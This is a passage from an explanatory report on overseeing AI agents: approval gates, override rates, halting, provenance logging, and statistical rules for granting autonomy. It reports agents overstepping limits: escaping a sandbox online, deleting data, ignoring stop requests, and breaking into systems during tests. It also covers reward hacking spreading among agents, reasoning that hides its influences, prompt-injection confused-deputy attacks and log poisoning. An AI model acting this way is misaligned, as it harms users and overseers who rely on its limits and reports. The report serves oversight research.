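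This helps explain how a classifier can score 89% in one test and 46% in another. The commands shown to Anthropic's testers and classifier were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's files looks just like deleting your own. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would also struggle to tell those two apart. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so stating the scope also left fewer decisions to check. If an organisation can write the scope as a fixed rule, as the shop can with its refund limits, a policy engine can enforce it without relying on a classifier.

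Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human reviewers therefore get fewer requests, but organisations have more reason to check whether they review well.

### What an override rate can show

IMDA advises organisations to audit their reviewers as well as their agents. Measures include the override rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that reviewers reject or change, and reviewers' response times. IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and that quick responses may indicate fatigue or automation bias. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

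A low override rate is ambiguous because it depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers never reject a good request,

override rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests caught

Suppose Priya and Tom each review 100 refunds and reject two. Priya's batch contained two bad refunds and she caught both, so her rejection rate is 2% × 100% = 2%. Tom's contained 20 and he caught two, so his is 20% × 10% = 2%. A manager who compared only their rejection rates would see no difference, although Tom approved 18 bad refunds.

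Anthropic's finding in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts has the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more revealing. People may pay more attention to one plan than to a long series of commands, although they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts, and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions.

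Response times give a manager some evidence of how carefully a clerk reviewed a request. A clerk who approves a refund in three seconds can't have read a long complaint, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Response times are most useful for comparing similar requests, since an expert can safely approve an easy one quickly.

A better check is to mix in requests the organisation already knows are bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding these to the approval stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a clerk overrides 2% of real requests and rejects 12 of 20 planted ones. The clerk seems to catch about 60% of bad requests, so about 2% ÷ 60% = 3.3% of the agent's real proposals are bad. With only 20 planted requests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the share of bad proposals between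 about 2.6% and 5.1%. The estimate also assumes that planted requests are as hard to spot as real bad ones. The application must refuse to pay a planted refund even if the clerk approves it.

Once the shop knows how well its clerks review, it can change their working conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes limiting each person's review load and reserving some decisions entirely for people so that they keep the necessary skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people review work whose approval benefits them. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes.

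### Tencent's graded approvals

Tencent tries to limit fatigue in CodeBuddy by matching the approval to the action. The agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. It also needs approval to run a shell command, but the developer can make that approval permanent for a project or a type of command. Network requests need approval too, and the first connection to an outside tool server triggers an extra check. A team can loosen these settings for a prototype that holds no live credentials and tighten them for a project with access to production systems.

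Approvals for shell commands can last longer than approvals for edits, which seems odd because a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent relies on its monitoring to trigger a new approval request when a command looks suspicious, so the safety of this arrangement depends on that monitoring.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For example, when it proposes a dense line of code that backs up a database, it tells the developer where the copy will go and that the original won't change. This addresses the problem of approval prompts that reviewers can't understand, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation relies on it being correct. An agent misled by a prompt injection might describe a harmful command as harmless. Tencent's case study doesn't include override rates or response times, so it can't show whether developers review these requests any better.

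Other companies combine approving with watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, declined the riskiest tasks, and worked on sensitive sites such as email only while a person actively supervised it.

### What it takes to step in

Watching protects an organisation only if someone notices the problem and can stop the agent before it has done serious harm. The delay has three parts:

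time to stop = time to alert + time to decide + time to halt

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was quick to detect that an agent had got online but slow to stop it. The agent, which was running in a training sandbox, found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that about 12 minutes passed between the agent's first answered question and an alert, and that someone on the staff took three more minutes to acknowledge the alert. An automatic shutdown should have followed, but the agent's training went on until staff ended it by hand, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

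In November, OpenAI described a much faster halt in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its account of how it contains models from training to release. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If someone had used it as soon as they acknowledged September's alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have passed before anyone noticed the problem, so an even faster halt would have made little difference.

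According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system or a person marks a job for stopping. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if Control Room itself fails.

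The stop mechanism has to be outside the model because an agent may ignore a request to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop. Control Room works without the agent's cooperation because an agent can't choose another action without model output.

A halt can't undo an action the agent has already taken. At PocketOS, the deletion would have finished before a 35-second halt took effect. For an action like that, an organisation needs either an approval gate or a way to undo it, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. If the organisation has two days to restore the data, it can manage with a halt that takes a few minutes.

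The alert also has to cover several actions together. OpenAI added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action after failures during internal use of a long-running model, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). For example, the shop's alert could go off at ten refunds to new customers in an hour.

If the shop holds refunds for a day before paying them, it can watch small refunds instead of approving each one. An alert would go to the clerk on duty, who could set the policy engine to refuse all further refunds and cancel those still waiting. The clerk would need the authority to do this without asking a manager. Emails in the agent's own words still need approval before they are sent, because the shop can't take back a promise that a customer has read.

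The arrangement fails if an alert arrives at three in the morning and the clerk on duty is asleep. The shop could have the alert suspend refunds automatically until someone has looked at it. A false alarm would then hold up honest customers' refunds for a few hours, which is a small delay when every refund already waits a day.

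## Does a log show what an agent did and why?

A clerk who finds refunds suspended in the morning will open the log to learn what the agent did overnight. The clerk can use the hash chain to verify that nobody has altered the entries, but not to find out whether the agent took other actions that weren't logged or why it proposed a refund it should have refused. The case for starting with a complete record depends on being able to answer both questions from the log, which is often impossible with real logs.

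### Actions missing from the log

An application records the calls it sends to a tool, but usually not what the tool then does. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool came from an outside supplier whose code also copied each order to an analytics company. The shop's log would show hundreds of ordinary lookups but not the copying. A separate record of network traffic might reveal it. Shah and Kathrotia, who have designed a more thorough kind of log for agents, still list routes that a log doesn't cover as an unsolved problem.

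Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both Anthropic's biological-weapons filters and the logging of suspicious traffic on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. This lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and affected about 50,000 people's conversations. Anyone who checked for flagged conversations would have found none and might have assumed there was nothing to flag. The conversations were with models rather than agents, but the same fault could affect an agent's log. An organisation can guard against this by sending a harmless test event through each route every day and checking that it reaches the log.

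In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to another case the company disclosed, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

When agents share a key, the log can't show which of them took an action. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among agents, never change or protect poorly. An attacker with a stolen key appears in the records as the agent, and software that looks for unusual behaviour may miss the impostor until something clearly abnormal happens. If each agent has its own key, the log can show which agent's key was used, but not whether a thief was using it. To detect a thief who pays refunds directly through the payment provider, the shop would have to check the provider's statement against its own log for refunds that its application never requested.

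That comparison is hard because the times in the two companies' records may not match. Priya approved the kettle refund at 14:06:12, and the application paid it at 14:06:31. If the provider's clock were 40 seconds slow, its record would show the payment at 14:05:51, before the approval. A shared reference number can link the two entries, but neither company can correct the order of events using only its own log.

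Split records can also hide a repeated action. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that when an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, the system may act on a single approval several times, with a new single-use token each time. Every token is valid, so a log of tokens looks correct. The issuer has to count how many times the system uses each approval.

Even a log without these gaps may be too long to read. If the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day with ten entries each, a person spending ten seconds on each entry would need about 28 hours to read one day's log.

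### The procurement agent

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes a hypothetical case in which the log records the harmful actions but still misleads its readers. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

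An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. Through the tool, the attacker can use the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The procurement agent has become a confused deputy, carrying out the attacker's requests under its own trusted identity. As a result, the log entries look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to discover the fraud.

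Suppose a log entry records a fraudulent $18,000 supplier payment. The entry shows the right agent, an approved tool and a policy decision of "allow", just as it would for an honest payment. An investigator could tell the two apart by finding out whether the agent got the bank account number from the signed contract or from the compromised tool. Most logs of tool calls include the account number but not its source.

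### Recording where information came from

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording that missing history. The code that runs between a model's replies, which they call the harness, moves information, or "state", among four places: the text in front of the model, the full transcript of the session, the agent's long-term memory, and the outside files and systems it acts on. They call each movement a state transfer, and they also count handing a task to a sub-agent as one.

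A transfer can let in unchecked text, lose information when it rewrites text, or restore only part of an earlier state after an error. The harness writes a record each time.

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a message or tool result | The agent follows an outsider's instruction | The source, trust level and sensitivity of each piece of text, and the call that produced it |
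| Loading rules, tool descriptions and memories | Nothing enforces a written rule | Which versions it loaded, and which control enforces each rule |
| Shortening a long conversation | The summary omits a user's restriction | Which restrictions and identifiers it kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full text |
| Saving a memory | The agent stores a false or planted claim | The source text, its trust level, any check of the claim, and who or what saved it |
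| Merging memories | A claim loses its source, or an outdated fact survives | The original entries, the authority behind them, and those it replaced |
| Taking an action | The agent exceeds its authority | The tool and values, the sources behind them, the approval, how often the system has used that approval, and the time |
| Undoing steps | Part of the abandoned work remains | Which saved versions it restored, and which outside effects it could not undo |
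| Delegating to a sub-agent | An error spreads, or the sub-agent gets too much authority | The task, its sources, the permissions it passed on, and the result |

Each record identifies the information that went in and came out, so an investigator can trace an action back through the links. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the shop never asks for photographs of broken kettles, and the agent saves this to its memory. The harness later merges that note with others and drops the fact that it came from a customer. In April, another customer complains about a kettle, and the agent tells Priya that shop policy requires no photograph. She approves the refund. An ordinary log would contain a valid request and a valid approval. With the transfer records, an investigator could trace the refund to the merged note and then to the first customer's message.

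Information about sources is easily lost. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which merging memories gave them more authority than their sources justified in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In another test they cite, programs that shorten conversations kept on average only 17% of users' restrictions.

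To find out whether transfer records help locate a failure, they built a version of their design and ran it on 240 prepared sequences of steps. Half were harmless. They put faults into the other 120, with 20 examples of each of six kinds, including lost restrictions, reused approvals and memories that had gained authority. They then compared four sets of records and checks:

| Records and checks | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
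|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's standard spans for AI | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious and caused many false alarms. The fixed rules missed only restrictions that were lost when a summary paraphrased them, and detecting those requires a model. The researchers could trace only 48.3% of faults to the right step after removing the links between pieces of information from the full records, and only 65.0% after instead removing the approvals and the details needed to check a rollback.

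This is good evidence that an investigator needs to know where an agent's information came from as well as what the agent did. It is weaker evidence that a real organisation would reach 98.3%, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose the same kinds of failure. They have not tested the system on live agents at work. It raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The shop's own log would probably do better than the standard spans, since it already includes approvals, but an investigator could not use it to trace a claim once the agent had saved that claim to memory.

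Recording transfers takes little computing time. The typical delay was 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second, and a thousand records took up about half a megabyte. Checks that call a model take much longer, and attackers can try to influence that model too, using hostile text.

A link to a message proves that the agent had access to it, but the message may not have caused the action. If the shop has kept everything the model received, it can rerun the case several times with the customer's claim and several times without it. If the agent proposes the refund only when the claim is present, the claim probably caused the proposal.

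### What a model's written reasoning can explain

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an application can save the text. This reasoning is better evidence of why an agent acted than the explanations that the agents at Replit and PocketOS gave after deleting data, because it comes before the action and can influence it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) demonstrates this influence using pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. The researchers gave each history the reasoning written for the other. With reasoning that treated the file as unlocked, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and 41 of 104 pairs, respectively. In a variant where the file's status changed partway through, the researchers changed the history but kept the reasoning the same, and Qwen3-8B's decision whether to move the file changed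 in at most two pairs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simple grid worlds, where agents' actions followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

An agent's written reasoning can influence its action and still leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model relies on it and whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. The refund agent might likewise give in to a customer who threatens to post a bad review, but write only that the order is less than 30 days old. That would be true, and an auditor who read it would have no reason to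 suspect that the threat played a part.

The reasoning can also be sound until its last step. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. An agent might note that an order is 34 days old and the limit is 30, then conclude that the customer qualifies. Here the text would help the shop by showing that the agent had the right facts but misapplied the rule.

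Training may make written reasoning less informative. If developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to leave out whatever would look bad. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to such grading pressure many times. When Anthropic added a monitoring classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging models to evade it, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

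An investigator can therefore use the agent's written reasoning as a lead, but the absence of anything suspicious in it is very weak evidence of innocence. If the agent wrote "the customer says a manager approved this", the shop knows which message to examine and can ask the manager. The log should store the reasoning separately from the facts the application recorded, labeled as the model's own account.

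The instructions an agent received can matter as much as its reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An investigator who had only the commands would see a break-in. An investigator who also had the instructions would need to ask whether Claude believed it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning is some of the little evidence available.

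Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine transcripts to work out what the behaviour reveals about the model. The transcripts made this analysis possible, but the harm had already happened.

### Letting models read the logs

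Since nobody can read millions of transcripts, companies increasingly have models do it. Anthropic used an agent to search for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and found three of its four incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic found that group in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

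It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A preliminary scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but the sample is very small. A method that caught only 40% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. The four may also have been unusually alike, since they all came from tests by the same partner.

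Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 review the 133 million contractor exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model made this review feasible, since staff could not have read every exchange themselves. The Next Web does not report how many harmful conversations the model missed, and without that figure it is hard to judge how reassuring the result is.

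Published tests suggest that models reading agents' logs can miss a lot. Shah and Kathrotia cite these results:

- **Finding the cause.** On Who&When, a 2025 collection of logs from failed groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. A newer method that traces dependencies between events has done better.
- **Detecting unsafe behaviour.** On records of coding and command-line work, off-the-shelf models caught at most 49% of cases. Many involved an agent failing to do something it should have done, which leaves no suspicious action for a reader to notice.
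- **False alarms.** A monitor that applied formal rules to old logs caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

The last result concerns rules rather than a model, but no reader of the log can recover an unrecorded approval. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 daily conversations would produce about 290 false alarms, and the clerk checking them would soon be as tired as a clerk approving every refund.

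The shop can measure what its log reader misses by having a person check some of the conversations the log reader did not flag. If the person reads 300 at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the unflagged conversations could still be bad, or about 100 in 10,000. The shop could measure the log reader's catch rate more directly by planting known bad refunds in the log.

Attackers can also plant text in the log to mislead its reader. Customers' messages are logged, so one could include an instruction to treat the conversation as safe. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple check on where text had come from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it, instead of relying on the origin stated in the text.

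### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Companies that build AI models face the same questions about their own agents, and outsiders have begun to check their answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic judged the risk low, up from very low in February. It bases this judgement on tests of the models' abilities and behaviour, and on safeguards including sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, and automated review of agents' records after they act.

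METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

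They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company left out of the published version. Claude had raised a related concern when Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft. The Next Web reports that Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an outline. A model's opinion of its maker's report should be treated with caution, but an outside reviewer also found that the withheld material mattered.

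Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though METR writes that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusion changed. For an earlier review of a February report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) had received other material as well as an unredacted copy. The October review is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's report did not establish that the company's monitoring works, but weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reported in August that it had meanwhile extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, so some of the gaps may have closed.

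An auditor can learn more by choosing which records to examine. The auditor should pick 50 payments from the payment provider's statement and ask the shop for the matching log entries, including the messages the agent had read. Any payment without an entry would reveal a gap that checking the log alone could not find. If the shop picked 50 refunds from its own log, every one would have an entry.

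## How much evidence justifies more autonomy?

The shop put refunds of up to $100 in Tier 2, where a clerk must approve each one, until it knew how often clerks reject them. Its log now holds several hundred proposed refunds, each with a clerk's decision. The head of customer service wants to know whether that record is good enough to let the agent pay these refunds without approval.

A reviewed log can justify giving an agent more autonomy over an action if the action happens often, people notice when it fails, and the organization can tolerate a few failures. The log is not enough if the agent has hardly ever taken the action or if the first failure would be ruinous.

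### The rule of three

Suppose clerks have reviewed 300 proposed refunds and found nothing wrong. The agent may still make mistakes, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds has a 74% chance of handling 300 without a failure. But the shop can work out the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

Let p be the chance that any one refund is bad. If the refunds are independent, the chance of n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

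(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean refunds, it gives 3/300, so the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Some systems stop requiring approval for an action after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, because an agent that fails that often would still have a 5% chance of earning ten in a row. The 25.9% is not the chance that the next action will fail.

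The shop doesn't have to start over after a single failure. It can reach the same 1% bound with one failure in about 475 refunds, or two in about 630, as long as it chooses the batch size before it starts counting. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells a system for checking agents' actions, reset the count to zero after every rejection and stop requiring approval for the action after an unbroken run. The run is 59 for an operator who tolerates a 5% failure rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually get 59 in a row by luck, after 392 approvals on average. Taneja and Weber give that figure as a measure of reviewers' time, but it also means that the 95% confidence applies to a single batch of 59, not to the first unbroken run in a long series.

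### From a failure rate to a loss

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what a failure costs:

expected loss per action = failure rate × cost of a failure

A reasonable limit on that loss is what the shop would save by skipping review. A clerk paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes reviewing a refund costs the shop $1. If a bad refund loses $100, the shop can tolerate a failure rate of 1%, so it needs about 300 clean refunds.

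Now take an agent that pays suppliers, where sending money to the wrong account loses $50,000. A ten-minute check costs $5, so the tolerable failure rate is 5/50,000, or 0.01%. The company would need 3/0.0001 = 30,000 clean payments. In general,

clean actions needed ≈ 3 × cost of a failure ÷ tolerated expected loss

| Action | Cost of a failure | Tolerated loss per action | Clean actions needed | Time at 20 a day |
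|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $20 | $20 | $1 | 60 | 3 working days |
| Refund of up to $100 | $100 | $1 | 300 | 15 working days |
| Supplier payment | $50,000 | $5 | 30,000 | About 6 years |

A company that made only 20 such payments a week would need almost 29 years. It would replace the model many times before then, and each replacement would make the old record weaker evidence. A track record can therefore justify autonomy within weeks for frequent, low-stakes actions, but the company needs another safeguard for rare, high-stakes ones. It could keep the approval gate, or reduce the cost of a failure by capping the amount or delaying the payment.

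Expected loss is an average, so it can be low even when one possible loss would destroy the organisation. Even a low failure rate also adds up over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate will fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. They reason that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable, so their system never grants autonomy for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including destructive commands, access to credentials and releases to live systems.

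### What an audit can miss

Once the agent pays small refunds alone, the shop has to rely on audits of a sample. If 1% of refunds are bad, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Most audits of that size would therefore find no bad refunds, even if reviewers recognised every one they saw. If reviewers recognised only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 26%.

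| Refunds reviewed | Chance of finding a failure if 5% are bad | If 1% are bad | If 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |

The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the share of cases reviewed. If problems are equally common, auditing 50 of 60,000 payments is about as likely to find one as auditing 50 of 2,000.

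A shop that copied Dayos's fortnightly audits and reviewed 50 refunds each time would need six audits, or about three months, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad refund if 1% were bad. By then, an agent paying 20 refunds each working day would have paid about 12 bad ones, costing up to $1,200. The shop might accept that loss, but if the agent were paying suppliers, the same delay could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

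*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends the methods that factories use to decide how many products to inspect. It also recommends that teams record their sampling rate and review it regularly. The sample has to be random. Reviewers should look at suspicious refunds too, but if they add those to the sample, they can't use it to estimate the overall failure rate.

### When a clean record misleads

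The rule of three counts only failures that reviewers notice. If clerks catch 60% of bad refunds, the shop needs 3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6) = 500 clean refunds, not 300, to support a 1% bound on the rate of bad refunds. The shop can estimate the catch rate by planting bad requests, as Weber and Taneja also recommend in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026).

The shop also has to count the refunds the agent proposed, not only the ones it paid. If clerks had rejected one proposal in ten, a list of completed refunds would still look clean, but an agent acting alone would have paid the rejected ones too. Taneja and Weber warn that a clean run may then be evidence about the reviewer, not the agent. Counting every rejection as a failure accounts for the mistakes clerks catch, but not the ones they miss.

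Similar cases provide less evidence than varied ones. Suppose the 300 refunds concern only 30 faulty products, with ten almost identical complaints about each. In the worst case, the 300 refunds count as only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 10%.

Failures may also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved 20,111 agents using six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent's clean record from working alone is therefore weak evidence of how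 it will behave once it can read other agents' work.

An agent's record may also be weaker evidence when conditions change. A record from the spring may not cover gift returns in January, and 300 refunds of about $15 provide little evidence about refunds of $90. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades successfully with simulated money. Its record supports the claim that it can build a strategy and respect simulated limits, but doesn't fully support claims about live markets, where the agent's own orders may move prices and losses are real.

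The assumption most likely to fail for the refund agent is that nobody is trying to trick it. A record of 300 honest complaints contains no evidence about how it would handle a fraudster's message. Once the agent pays without a clerk, fraudsters also have more reason to look for wording that works, and anyone who finds it can reuse and share it. Failures could then jump from almost none to most of the day's refunds. The shop should test the agent with deliberate attacks before letting it pay alone, and keep the limits in its policy engine afterwards. A cap of $1,000 a day would limit the loss to $1,000 before the next morning, even if an attack always worked.

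### When the model changes

A record collected with one model may not apply to the next. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

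Rates also differ between models from the same developer. In November, Gray Swan published results for two Google models six days apart, reporting 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5, though the true figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. None of the scenarios described involves refunds, so the shop can't use these numbers as its own failure rate. But they are good evidence that switching models can raise or lower an agent's failure rate several-fold. A shop that moved to a cheaper model could lose most of the safety its record had demonstrated.

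A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers ran eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same GPT-4o version identifier. An effect that was strong in May had disappeared in June. The researchers concluded that the provider had silently updated the model, although they had no direct evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. Ordinary variation in the model's output could explain that as easily as an update.

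The model name in the log is therefore not enough to detect a change. The shop can also keep a fixed set of old complaints and run them through the agent regularly. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions of a system choose different outcomes:

D = P(outcome from the old version ≠ outcome from the new version)

If the shop reruns 500 complaints and the agent treats 15 of them differently, D is 3%, and staff can read those 15 to see which version was right. D doesn't count differences within an outcome, such as one version proposing a $40 refund and the other an $80 refund, so the shop has to compare the amounts separately.

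*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the code that coordinates them changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about new models. It calls for suspending the agent at once, discarding the old baseline and reinstating the agent only after it passes new tests, with no exceptions for the top two tiers. The shop can take a less drastic step by sending refunds back to the clerks while the agent continues to look up orders.

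### Published rules for promotion and demotion

The most detailed public rules are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which names four levels of autonomy after job titles. A "Junior" agent needs approval for every action, while a "Senior" one acts within limits and tells people afterwards. To become Senior, a Junior agent must spend at least four weeks at that level, have people accept more than 95% of its recommendations, and have no critical incidents. It must also pass security tests, show that it is useful to the business, and get approval from its technical, security and business owners. The top level, "Principal", requires eight weeks as a Senior agent and more than 99% accuracy. A Principal agent loses that status after any significant incident.

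The framework sets a minimum time but no minimum number of actions. An agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks, all accepted, could pass the performance test even though its true failure rate might be as high as 14%. The 95% threshold is also loose for refunds, which the Cloud Security Alliance lists as suitable work for a Senior agent. At 20 refunds a day, it could allow nearly one bad refund daily. The framework requires adversarial testing only at the Principal level, which is too late for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

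*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) sets minimum numbers for agents that release software. An agent reaches the highest level of autonomy after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. An agent with that record could still have a true failure rate of about 10% and a violation rate of about 3%, which are high for changes to live software.

Companies that use agents have published less. Arun Malik of Microsoft Azure Networking describes an agent system that repairs faults in a large cloud network (Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*). To gain autonomy, it must perform well for a minimum period on five measures:

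- how many incidents it resolves correctly without help
- how long it takes
- how often it acts wrongly or unnecessarily
- how often the system has to undo its changes
- how often people override it

If the system Malik describes fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically loses autonomy for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can return to only making suggestions. Malik reports that it resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults alone and that fewer than 5% of its repairs are unnecessary. But he doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The security company Sublime's published framework has five levels of autonomy and requires evidence for each increase (bfilar, *Trust, Then Autonomy*). It doesn't give numerical thresholds either.

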